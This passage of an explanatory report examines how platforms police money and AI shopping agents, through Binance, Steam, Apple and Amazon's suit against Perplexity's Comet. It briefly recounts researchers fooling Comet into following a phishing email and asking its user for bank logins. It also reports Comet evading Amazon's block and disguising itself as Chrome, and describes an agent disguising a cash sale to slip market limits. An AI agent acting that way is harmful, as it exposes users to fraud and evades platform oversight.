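Meta also considered adopting universal verification before governments demanded it, as the model by DeMarzo and colleagues would predict. In November 2024, staff argued that acting early would let Meta set its own timetable and definitions. They planned an announcement for 2025, postponed it and then cancelled it after the leadership changed its mind. The threat of a government mandate may not have been strong enough. In mid-2024, one strategy document had called compulsory worldwide verification a "black swan", meaning an improbable disaster.

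Earning money from advertising does not stop every company from verifying advertisers. Google also relies largely on advertising revenue, but it announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90%. It may have had less revenue to lose, or it may have valued its reputation more. Either difference would affect whether the condition holds, even though Google still cares about money.

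### The pressure on Meta since then

Meta's estimate of $1 billion in fines now looks low. California's Santa Clara County sued it over scam ads in May 2026, and in October Rhode Island became the first US state to do so. The state wants civil penalties, compensation for consumers and the profits from the ads (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year. It also joined 14 other technology companies and police from ten countries in an operation against West African scammers (Meta, 2026, *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown*).

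How much of the harm Meta will have to bear, which is *s* in the sealing condition, is still unclear. Meta argues that Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from much of the liability for what other people post, protects it from such claims. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group that is fighting Meta in court, disputes this, as MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports.

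On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, by failing to protect users from scam ads. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to an Associated Press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still contest them.

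If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Based on 2024 revenue, the maximum would be $9.9 billion, about as much as the highest estimate of what universal verification would cost Meta in the first year. But the revenue lost to verification would recur every year, and the Commission might well choose a smaller fine.

A fine under the same cap would do little to deter the operator in the invented example. It collects $240 million a year in fees, so the largest possible fine would be $14.4 million, while leaving the boundary open earns it an extra $90 million a year.

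## What have operators done when money crossed their own boundaries?

Operators of digital economies have tended to close leaks in their boundaries quickly when the leaks cost them money, but slowly or only on paper when the leaks earned them money. The sealing condition predicts this pattern. Meta's documents on scam ads fit it, but Meta was not really policing a boundary. Second Life, Steam, Binance and Apple's App Store are closer examples because their operators had rules about where money or customers could go and had to decide whether to enforce them.

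Most users of Steam and Binance were people, but the gambling sites that used Steam relied on automated accounts, and some of Binance's largest American customers were firms that traded by algorithm.

### Second Life's banks

Linden Lab, a San Francisco company, opened the virtual world Second Life in 2003. According to a FindLaw column on Second Life's banks, users make clothes, houses and other virtual goods and sell them to one another for Linden dollars, which they can convert into US dollars. Linden Lab ran the main currency exchange and took a fee on trades, but it earned more by charging for virtual land.

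Ginko Financial, a bank inside Second Life, took deposits in Linden dollars and offered more than 40% interest, according to Finextra's *Second Life cracks down on unregulated banks*. Users began to suspect a pyramid scheme, in which old depositors are paid with new depositors' money, and rushed to withdraw. Ginko collapsed in August 2007, owing customers more than $750,000 in real money.

Linden Lab had not been worried. Its founder, Philip Rosedale, believed that banks could operate in Second Life without regulation and likened Ginko to Grameen Bank, which makes small unsecured loans to poor people in Bangladesh.

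Linden Lab reversed its position five months after the collapse. Its announcement, reprinted in Creativeshed's *Virtual banking* (2008), banned anyone without proof of a government registration or a financial charter from offering interest or a direct return on investment through an object in Second Life, such as a virtual cash machine. The ban took effect on January 22, 2008. Linden Lab had received complaints about several other banks, some of which promised as much as 60% a year. Under its *Policy regarding inworld banks*, the company removes the machines and may suspend offenders, close their accounts or take their land.

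The ban set off another bank run. Miller (2008) described a virtual bank packed with avatars wanting their money back. The announcement probably brought forward some losses. But Linden Lab thought most of these banks would collapse anyway, and waiting would have let them take in more deposits.

The banks contributed little to Linden Lab's income, so it had little to lose from the ban, while distrust of the Linden dollar could have hurt its whole business. No public authority appears to have ordered the ban, though Space Daily's *Second Life cracks down on virtual world banking* lists legal hazards among the reasons. FBI agents had already looked at Second Life's casinos in early 2007, at Linden Lab's invitation, and the company banned gambling that July. In *Virtual banking*, the game designer Raph Koster called the bank ban the second big intrusion of the real world into the virtual one,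 after gambling.

Linden Lab also avoided judging which banks were sound. It said that it "isn't, and can't start acting as, a banking regulator", The Escapist reported. It relied on public authorities to decide who could be a bank, and used its own powers to remove everyone else. *Second Life Welcomes Bank Regulators*, published by CITP, a Princeton research centre, called this a significant step because virtual worlds had until then tried to avoid real-world regulation.

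The operator of an agent market could likewise require any dealer who lends dollars against credits to hold a licence, but this would work only where the law licenses such lending.

Linden Lab kept open its own exchange, where it earned a fee when users cashed out Linden dollars, but restricted outside ones. In March 2013, FinCEN, the US Treasury's bureau against money laundering, published guidance on why businesses that exchange virtual currencies count as money transmitters. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023) later cited this guidance against Binance. Two months after the guidance, Linden Lab barred outside websites from trading in Linden dollars, though it soon let approved ones sell them. The change reduced Linden Lab's legal risk and removed competitors to its exchange, so it may have been meant to limit that risk, protect fee income or both.

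In August 2019 Linden Lab moved users' US dollar balances to Tilia, a subsidiary set up as a licensed money transmitter. The company had banned the banks before any authority required it to, but it sought licences for its own exchange only after the government had published its view of the law.

### Steam's weapon skins

Valve runs Steam, a large online store for PC games, and makes the Counter-Strike series. Counter-Strike players buy keys to open virtual containers, each holding a random item, often a decorative weapon finish called a skin. A key costs $2.49, and many buyers get an item worth less than that, according to God is Geek's *New York Attorney General Sues Valve Over Alleged Illegal Loot Box Gambling*. A few skins sell for thousands of dollars.

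Players can sell their items on Valve's Steam Community Market, where Valve adds a 15% fee to the price of a Counter-Strike item. A skin listed at $100 therefore costs the buyer $115. The seller's $100 goes into a Steam balance, which the seller can spend on games and hardware but can't withdraw as cash, so in principle money could enter Steam but not leave.

But Valve also let players trade items directly, and gambling sites used this as a way out:

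1. A player logs in to the gambling site with a Steam account and sends a skin to an automated Steam account that the site controls.
2. The site gives the player chips worth about as much as the skin.
3. The player bets the chips, for example on roulette or a Counter-Strike match.
4. A winner exchanges chips for another skin, which the automated account delivers.
5. The winner sells that skin for cash on an outside marketplace.

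Valve could see the transfers in the first and fourth steps, but both could look like gifts. It could not see the bets or the cash sale.

Valve introduced trading in 2011. The Washington State Gambling Commission says it first contacted the company about skin gambling in February 2016, and a player sued Valve in June. On July 13 Valve announced that the gambling sites were breaking its user agreements. It said it had no business relationship with them and had never received revenue from them. A week later it sent letters to 23 sites, giving them ten days to stop.

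In October the commission ordered Valve to stop allowing skin transfers for gambling and threatened civil or criminal action. Valve denied breaking the law. It refused to switch off trading or the login system, because both had many legitimate uses. Some sites closed, but others continued or opened later.

Valve had a fair argument against ending all trading, which would have punished players who never gambled. But it left the gambling sites alone until a regulator and a private plaintiff complained.

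Valve was much more decisive in October 2019, when it stopped players from trading or reselling newly bought Counter-Strike keys. It said fraud networks were using keys to turn their gains into cash, and that it believed fraud was behind nearly all the keys players traded or sold. A thief could buy keys with a stolen card and resell them to other players. When the card's owner disputed the charge, Valve probably bore much of the loss, because shops usually have to refund such payments. The ban cost Valve little, since honest players could still buy keys from it at full price. It also ended competition from second-hand keys. No public authority is known to have asked for the ban.

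Valve did not stop players from selling skins for cash on outside marketplaces. On February 25, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the company, alleging that its containers are illegal gambling. According to Gaming Intelligence, James's office found that Valve facilitated and even assisted these marketplaces. The market for Counter-Strike skins had reportedly passed $4.3 billion by March 2025.

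Sales on outside marketplaces avoid Valve's 15% fee, which gives Valve a reason to stop them. But they also make keys more attractive, because buyers might win an item they can sell for cash. Tech Edition's *New York attorney general accuses Valve of promoting illegal gambling* reports that Valve allegedly earned billions of dollars from Counter-Strike keys and tens of millions in fees from the Steam market, which would make its key income at least ten times its fee income. If the allegations are right, outside sales cost Valve some market fees but supported its much larger income from keys.

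Valve disputes the claims. According to an abstract of *Sports Litigation Alert*'s *Valve Responds to the New York Attorney General Lawsuit* (2026), Valve points out that companies have long sold physical and digital mystery boxes, defends players' ability to transfer what they own, and cites its work against gambling and fraud. The point about transfers has some force, since a buyer of trading cards can resell them too.

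New York wants restitution for players and a fine of three times Valve's alleged illegal gains, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Sues Video Game Developer Valve* (2026). If restitution equalled the gains, Valve would pay four times those gains in total. A penalty of that size would deter any operator that thought it had more than a one in four chance of having to pay. But the law is unsettled. Players have also sued Valve in Washington state, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects, in its commentary *New York and Washington Take On the Final Boss of Loot Boxes* (2026), that the two cases could produce new law on whether loot boxes are gambling.

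### Binance's American customers

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, opened in July 2017 and charged a fee on each trade. Its boundary was supposed to keep out Americans. If it served them, it had to register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious transactions. In June 2019 it added to its terms that it was "unable to provide services to any U.S. person".

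US agencies described what happened next in their late 2023 settlements with Binance. Binance pleaded guilty and admitted the facts in its plea agreement, but neither admitted nor denied the agencies' other findings. The table combines findings from FinCEN's order, the CFTC's *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) and the Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*.

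| Date | What Binance said | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | It told a US authority that it had no business operations in that jurisdiction | It had no controls on US customers |
| June 2019 | Its terms excluded US persons | A year later, about 17.8% of its customers were still in the United States |
| August–September 2019 | It claimed to block US internet addresses | A pop-up asked visitors to click to confirm that they were not US persons |
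| August 2021 | Customers who had not verified their identity by October 19 would only be able to withdraw | It let them trade until May 2022 |

Binance wanted above all to keep its "VIP" customers, who traded the most. In 2019, VIPs from all countries accounted for two-thirds to three-quarters of its trading revenue. US VIPs at times brought in roughly 15% to 20% of its transaction fees, and in October 2020 one of them accounted for 12% of all trading on the platform. Many of these traders were market makers, which also made the exchange more useful to everyone else.

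In the summer of 2019, Binance managers planned how to keep the company's 22 most active US VIP customers. Changpeng Zhao, its founder and chief executive, said the aim was to reduce "the losses to ourselves" while keeping US regulators from troubling the company. That is close to a plain statement of the sealing condition. Staff privately asked customers who had already submitted American documents for new ones from an offshore company. They encouraged others to use a VPN, which hides a user's location.

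By October 2020 Binance had a written policy, called "VIP Handling", for moving US customers to new accounts. Staff transferred a customer's bonuses, fee level and withdrawal limits to the new account, so that only the account holder's name changed. Around the same time, Binance changed these users' country label in its database from "U.S." to "UNKWN". The chief compliance officer had already told a colleague, "On the surface we cannot be seen to have US users."

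FinCEN describes in detail how Binance treated one trading firm, "Customer A", which Binance's records identified as American from January 2018. In October 2020 an employee asked the compliance officer to exempt the firm from the rules on US customers. The compliance officer replied that management had become more cautious because the CFTC had just charged another exchange, BitMEX, but he approved the exemption the same day. Binance later granted Customer A further extensions because it was "a big client", and in late 2021 moved the firm's privileges to a new company in the British Virgin Islands.

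Customer A also traded about $1.2 billion with Merit Peak, which handled large orders for Binance and described itself as wholly owned by Zhao. An operator that trades in its own market has another reason to keep its best trading partners.

Between August 2017 and October 2022, US users generated more than $1.6 billion in profit for Binance. Its settlement with the Justice Department cost it $4.3 billion in forfeitures and fines, about 2.7 times as much. On those figures, an operator would expect to profit from breaking the rule if it put its chance of getting caught below 37%. The threshold was probably higher, since the profit figure may not include fees from other customers whom the American traders helped to attract. The CFTC also ordered Binance to give up $1.35 billion in gains and pay a penalty of the same size, and FinCEN imposed a $3.4 billion penalty. The agencies credited some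 payments against one another, so adding their totals would overstate what Binance owed.

Binance did not remove Customer A until it settled with FinCEN. Binance told the court that it had introduced comprehensive controls on US customers after the CFTC sued in March 2023. The settlements required it to leave the United States completely and to accept two monitors, one answering to the Justice Department for three years and the other overseen by FinCEN for five.

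The outcome was less severe for Zhao, who resigned as chief executive and agreed to pay the CFTC $150 million. According to FintecDaily's Chinese-language profile *探访加密货币大佬赵长鹏* (2026), he served four months in prison, received a pardon from President Trump in October 2025 and remains Binance's majority owner, with an estimated fortune of $114 billion. An owner who foresaw all this might still have chosen growth over compliance.

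Binance's 2023 settlement also covered US sanctions, because the company had caused at least $898 million in trades between users in the United States and Iran. In September 2026 it was under investigation over Iran again while still subject to a court-ordered monitor (Daodu, *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again*, 2026). That month, Manhattan prosecutors asked a court to seize $61 million held at Binance, which they describe as laundered proceeds of Iranian oil sales. By October the Justice Department had confirmed that it was reviewing whether Binance had kept to the settlement (FintecDaily, *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款*, 2026). Prosecutors had not accused the company or its staff of wrongdoing, and Binance said it was strengthening its controls and would cooperate.

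### Apple's ban on steering

Apple enforced its boundary easily. iPhone apps that sold digital goods generally had to use Apple's payment system, and Apple took a commission, normally 30%. Its rules also banned "steering", or using an app to send customers to a cheaper way to pay.

In August 2020 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, added its own payment option to the game and offered a discount to players who used it. Apple removed Fortnite from the App Store within hours, and Epic sued.

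Epic lost most of the case. But in 2021 the judge ordered Apple to stop enforcing its ban on steering (Park, 2026, *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal in Epic App Store Case*). The order took effect in January 2024, after appeals. Apple then let developers link to outside payment pages, but it showed users warning screens and charged a commission of 27% on the resulting purchases, or 12% for some developers. The table shows what this meant for a $10 purchase, assuming a payment processor charges 3%.

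| How the customer pays | Apple | Payment processor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the app, at 30% | $3.00 | Apple covers it | $7.00 |
| Through a link, at 27% | $2.70 | $0.30 | $7.00 |
| Through a link, with no commission | $0 | $0.30 | $9.70 |

A developer who added a link gained nothing and risked losing customers at the warning screen. In April 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt and barred it from charging any commission on linked purchases. She wrote that Phil Schiller, who ran the App Store, had advocated complying with the order, but that Tim Cook, the chief executive, had sided with the finance team.

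Apple's commission on links is good evidence that Apple was mainly protecting its fees. It was willing to let payments leave the App Store as long as it earned nearly as much from them, and a 27% commission does not protect customers from dishonest websites. The warnings might have helped some customers, and Apple can reasonably argue that developers owe it something for its technology wherever their customers pay. An appeals court partly accepted that argument in December 2025, when it upheld the contempt finding but left room for some commission. Retailers' bans on AI shopping agents raise a similar question about motive.

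The Supreme Court agreed on June 30, 2026 to hear Apple's appeal, according to *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding* (Constantin, 2026). *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review Epic Ruling* (Tsai, 2026) collects Apple's two arguments. Apple argues that charging commissions could not be contempt because the 2021 order did not mention them, and that the order should not cover every developer because Epic sued only for itself.

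In August the Supreme Court paused the lower court's proceedings for about 24 hours. When the pause ended, Apple proposed a 15% commission, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. For now, links in the United States carry no commission, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). Epic filed its brief on November 13, and the court will hear the case on January 11, 2027. Levytam (2026) reports in *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* that Epic's supporters include 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft.

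### What changed the operators' behaviour

An operator rarely closes or opens its whole economy at once. Linden Lab and Valve each closed one exit but kept a more profitable one open.

| Boundary | What a leak did to the operator's income | What the operator did | Who had acted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Life: unlicensed banks | Threatened trust in its currency | Banned them five months after Ginko failed | Users complained; no known official order |
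| Second Life: exchange for US dollars | Brought in fees | Kept it open and later licensed it | FinCEN, with its 2013 guidance |
| Steam: gambling sites | Probably raised demand for keys | Sent notices in 2016 but kept trading open | A state regulator and a private plaintiff |
| Steam: resale of keys | Probably caused fraud losses and reduced sales of new keys | Ended it for new keys in 2019 | Nobody, as far as is known |
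| Steam: cash sales of skins | Avoided the market fee but probably raised demand for keys | Left them largely open | New York sued in 2026 |
| Binance: US customers | Brought in a large share of fees | Banned them on paper in 2019 and removed Customer A only in the 2023 settlement | A US authority made contact by 2018 |
| Apple: outside payment | Cost it commission | Sealed it until a court intervened | Epic's lawsuit forced it open |

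These cases can't show how often operators fail, because failures are more likely to reach regulators and courts. Suppose that 90 out of 100 operators police their boundaries well and ten do not. If the authorities pursue six of those ten, and only one of the other 90 attracts enough attention to be written about, six of the seven well-known cases (86%) will be failures, even though the true failure rate is 10%. Second Life's ban on banks looks better than most of the other cases, and it is one of the few that did not become widely known through a lawsuit. Some failures never come to light, which creates a smaller bias in the other direction.

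The documents are slanted, because New York's complaint gives only the state's side and Binance negotiated its settlements. But Binance's internal messages are strong evidence of motive, because the staff who wrote them did not expect regulators to read them.

Technical difficulty explains little of the difference between the cases. Apple removed Fortnite within hours, and Valve stopped the resale of new keys with one update. Binance had an American passport and an ownership chart on file for Customer A. Skin gambling was the hardest to police because the bets took place elsewhere and the transfers looked like ordinary trades.

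Outside pressure worked best when it was specific and expensive for the operator. When a US authority contacted Binance in 2018, the company gave assurances and, a year later, added a sentence to its terms. The charges against BitMEX made Binance's managers more cautious, but they still exempted Customer A. Binance removed Customer A only after the CFTC had sued and FinCEN had negotiated over individual customers. Apple followed the wording of a general order while keeping nearly all of its commission, and it gave up the commission on links only when the judge expressly banned it.

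Apple's case also differs from the others because the court wanted Apple to open a boundary it had closed too tightly, whereas US agencies wanted Binance to close its own.

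## How do private operators police AI agents that trade today?

Private operators police trading agents mainly by writing terms of service and blocking software that violates them. The best-known rules keep other companies' agents out of shops built for people. This is almost the reverse of a sandbox economy, whose perimeter is meant to keep the agents' money in. Amazon has gone furthest in enforcing such rules, both in court and with technical blocks.

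### Amazon and the Comet browser

Perplexity, an AI start-up in San Francisco, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It works much like Google Chrome but has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon using a customer's account.

Amazon and Perplexity had argued about agents before. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) wrote that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few of its own Amazon accounts, which could make it hard for those customers to return goods. According to Kaba, Perplexity stopped and promised to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies agreed on terms.

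Amazon noticed Comet in early August 2025. A browser sends each website a short label, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software. Kaba wrote that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome, which made it hard to tell the agent from a person. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. On August 19 Amazon put up a technical barrier. According to the complaint, as reported by PPC Land, within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier. The companies dispute whether Perplexity changed the label knowingly.

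Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Unlike a contract, a hacking law can apply to a company that never accepted the website's terms. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

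### Who enters Amazon's computers?

Amazon won at first, when Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction (an order that applies while a case continues) on March 9, 2026. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems or using Amazon accounts for that purpose, and required it to destroy the data its agents had collected.

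Chesney relied on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that displayed people's contacts from several social networks in one place. Power Ventures kept triggering messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, and the court held that users' consent was no defence. Chesney called the Amazon case close, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction during Perplexity's appeal.

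On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw the injunction out. Circuit Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, based the decision on how Comet works:

1. A customer asks the Assistant to find, for example, a pack of batteries on Amazon.
2. The browser on the customer's computer requests the page from Amazon.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
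4. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
5. The browser on the customer's computer carries out the instruction.

Only the browser communicates with Amazon. Perplexity only receives pictures and sends instructions. To "access" a computer under the hacking law means to enter it, and Smith concluded that the customer does this, using the Assistant as a tool. The earlier decision against Power Ventures did not settle the matter, because the court in that case assumed access without discussing it.

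Smith also worried that if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, a customer who asked it to buy batteries might be guilty of helping. The hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real ambiguities in the defendant's favour.

Under the ruling, much depends on whose computers an agent uses to contact a website. Suppose a rival agent does the same shopping from a browser on its developer's servers. Amazon would receive the same searches and the same order, but the developer's computers would be contacting Amazon's directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns developers that such agents carry more legal risk. Developers therefore have a reason to run agents through customers' computers, which probably also makes the agents harder to distinguish from people.

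The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law, called the decision "a win for user control". But Smith decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under the two hacking laws, on the facts presented so far. Smith left open whether Perplexity might be liable for its agent's actions under other laws, or under the same laws if it turned out to control the Assistant more closely.

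Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

### What a platform can still do

In a footnote, Smith wrote that the ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Amazon soon did so against Meta, a much larger company. On September 20, it began blocking Muse, Meta's newly launched AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice saying that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to.

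At about the same time, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter because Smith limited the ruling to the facts before the court.

A platform in Amazon's position has roughly four options, each with a weakness:

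| Option | Target | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking claim based on new facts | The agent's developer | The platform must show that the developer itself enters its computers |
| Other claims, such as breach of contract | The developer | The Ninth Circuit has not decided whether they would succeed |
| Enforcing the terms of service | The customer who uses the agent | The platform would be punishing people who buy from it |
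| A technical block | The agent | The developer can change the software, as Amazon says Perplexity did within a day |

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, thinks that the court replaced a bad precedent with a better one but that Perplexity may still face other claims. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article, cites a precedent that helps Amazon, a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the case, the brokers operated the software themselves, much as users operate Comet.

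Goldman also worries about making customers liable. If websites could enforce any restriction they wrote, people would have to check whether they had permission before visiting each site. But websites need some legal power to keep out hostile software, and Goldman expects them to claim more than they need.

### Security or advertising?

Amazon's stated reasons are security and the quality of its service. In the letter, Kaba wrote that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details but disclaimed responsibility for keeping them safe. Kaba also cited researchers who had fooled Comet. In one test, Comet read an obvious phishing email, visited the fraudulent website and prompted its user for bank login details.

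Kaba wrote that Comet might miss the best price and did not let customers add an item to a delivery already on its way. An Amazon executive quoted by Customer Experience Dive said outside agents often got prices wrong and lacked customers' shopping histories.

The Ninth Circuit found this evidence weak. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's. Smith also called the supposed damage to the shopping experience abstract, and thought it unclear how far customers would hold the Assistant responsible for that damage when they had chosen to use the Assistant.

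Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves has better support. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), explains that an agent usually logs in with its user's credentials and so appears to be the user. A shop then can't refuse an order that goes beyond what the user authorised, and a court may have no record of who was responsible. The brief recommends that agents carry digital credentials showing who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has allowed it to do. Preferably, these credentials would last for one task and could be cancelled immediately.

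Perplexity explains Amazon's behaviour differently. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that Perplexity called Amazon's letter "bullying" and said Amazon cared more about showing customers ads, sponsored results and "confusing offers". EMARKETER also considers shopping agents a possible threat to Amazon's advertising business, because sellers pay for prominent places in search results and an agent may search instead of a person.

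Some invented numbers show when this would make a block profitable. Suppose Amazon earns $5 from a typical sale, plus $2 from the ads a person sees on the way to it. It earns only the $5 when an agent buys. If Amazon blocks the agent, a share *q* of those customers will shop on Amazon themselves, and the rest will buy elsewhere. Leaving aside the cost of the block, it pays when:

7*q* > 5

Amazon therefore gains if more than about 71% of the customers come back. A shop with no advertising income would never gain from a block in this example, because it would earn $5 from each sale either way. This may be partly why Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has opened its catalogue of a billion listings to buying agents.

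Amazon also has rival products. In April 2025 it introduced Buy for Me, an agent that buys goods from other retailers' websites while the customer stays in the Amazon app. In May 2026 it combined this with other features in Alexa for Shopping. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon gains by keeping customers in its app and collecting data on what they buy from competitors. They also note that Amazon does not tell customers how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives.

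Amazon says that any service buying on a customer's behalf should operate openly and respect a seller's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. The principle is reasonable, but Amazon's own agent would have to follow it too.

Amazon's ban is broader than security alone would require. Amazon could admit agents that identify themselves and pass a security test, but *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that it blocks outside agents from both browsing and shopping. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. The ban may also be a bargaining position, since the executive quoted by Customer Experience Dive expected Amazon to find ways to work with outside agents eventually.

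Amazon probably has both motives. It put up a barrier within weeks of noticing Comet and sued within about three months. That speed fits the earlier cases, in which operators moved quickly against leaks that cost them money.

### Would a duty of loyalty help?

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a legal duty of loyalty for companies that build or run agents, similar to a lawyer's duty to a client. It would apply when an agent acts for a user with delegated authority, starting with fields such as finance and healthcare. A company under this duty would have to:

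- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees
- keep the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests
- use data from the task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user consents to something else
- get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions

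They argue that disclosure alone would not be enough, since the user can't see which options the agent passed over. For example, an agent might book an expensive partner hotel without mentioning a cheaper, better-reviewed one. Private lawsuits would not solve the problem either, because each user would lose only a little and might never find out.

The duty would address an operator's conflict of interest with its users, but it would do little for outsiders. In the credit market described earlier, the design firm's agent was serving its owner loyally when it disguised a cash sale by "buying" a worthless report, so loyalty may make an agent better at evading the market's limits. To protect people outside the market, the law would need to impose a separate duty that sometimes overrides the user's wishes.

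### eBay and human review

eBay's rule is narrower than Amazon's and looks more like a safety measure. Since February 2026 its user agreement has banned "buy-for-me agents" and other automated tools that place orders without human review. It resembles the human approval that Tomašev and colleagues want for payments leaving a sandbox.

The rule is hard to enforce, though. If an agent fills in an order without identifying itself, eBay may not be able to tell whether the agent or its user clicked the final button. A user could also technically meet the review requirement by approving fifty purchases in a row without reading them.

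eBay has gone beyond this rule in practice. According to Apetrei, a reader of the technology site The Verge had used Muse for several weeks to compile a daily list of watches for sale on eBay, with prices, shipping details and notes on condition. Then Muse reported that eBay had blocked it. Muse was only reading listings, so the ban on unreviewed orders did not cover it.

When The Verge tested Muse in November, access was inconsistent. Muse sometimes sent users to outside websites that copied eBay's listings. The block therefore pushed some shoppers towards sites where eBay can't check whether listings are accurate.

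eBay did not explain why Muse had lost access. A spokesperson said that eBay has no blanket ban, permits some searching and navigation by agents, and blocks unauthorised scraping, including the collection of data to train AI models. eBay is also discussing agents with potential partners. As with Amazon, it is hard to separate the wish to prevent misuse from the wish to choose who may bring customers to the site and on what terms.

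Agents can still harm a shop. In October 2026 The Verge found that someone could use Muse to stop other people from buying items on The RealReal, a site for second-hand designer goods, by repeatedly adding the items to a shopping cart. The RealReal updated its defences against bots after the report.

### The x402 Foundation

The websites above can at least see the accounts that agents use. Under x402, a payment standard that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created in 2025, an agent can pay a website without having an account there. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) explains how a payment works:

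1. An agent asks a server for something that costs money, such as a set of weather data.
2. The server replies with "402", a web status code that had gone largely unused for decades, and states the price and where to send the money.
3. The agent signs a transfer, typically in USDC, a stablecoin. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value, in this case one US dollar.
4. A company called a facilitator confirms the transfer on a blockchain, and the server releases the data within seconds.

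Coinbase counted more than 160 million payments by agents in June 2026 on Base, its own blockchain network.

Coinbase has since given the standard to the x402 Foundation, which it set up with the internet company Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe. The foundation belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts shared software projects. It started work on July 14, 2026, with 40 members, as the Linux Foundation (2026) announced. They fall into three classes, whose rights and fees appear in the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*:

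| Class | Members at launch | Annual fee | Votes on the governing board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premier | 17, including Visa, Mastercard, Google, Stripe, Coinbase and Amazon's cloud division | $200,000 | One each |
| General | 18, mostly payment and cryptocurrency companies | $25,000 to $75,000, depending on size | One between them |
| Associate | 5 non-profit groups | None | None |

With the launch membership, premier members would hold 17 of the board's 18 votes. The board also picks the general members' representative from among their nominees. The charter reserves no seat for consumers, the public or a regulator. A government body could join as an associate but would have no vote. By comparison, brokers want a one- or two-seat majority on FINRA's board, and that proposal is controversial.

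Amazon's cloud division helps govern a standard that lets agents pay, even though Amazon's shop blocks outside agents. The two businesses have different incentives, because the cloud division can sell computing to agents and, unlike the shop, has no search ads to protect.

The foundation's board controls less than its membership suggests. It sets the budget, elects officers and adopts policies, but it has no say over the technical direction of x402, which has its own charter. The board can also set up conformance programmes, which test whether a product follows the standard and may be its nearest equivalent to a sanction. If a wallet failed, the foundation could presumably deny its maker a certification mark, but anyone could still use the wallet to pay.

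The x402 Foundation's charter gives it no duty to police the people and agents who use x402, and no power to inspect a payment, freeze money or expel a user. The foundation's members are companies that must follow its policies, but the charter does not make them answerable for their customers' payments. The NASD, by contrast, had a duty to enforce rules against dealers, which it neglected.

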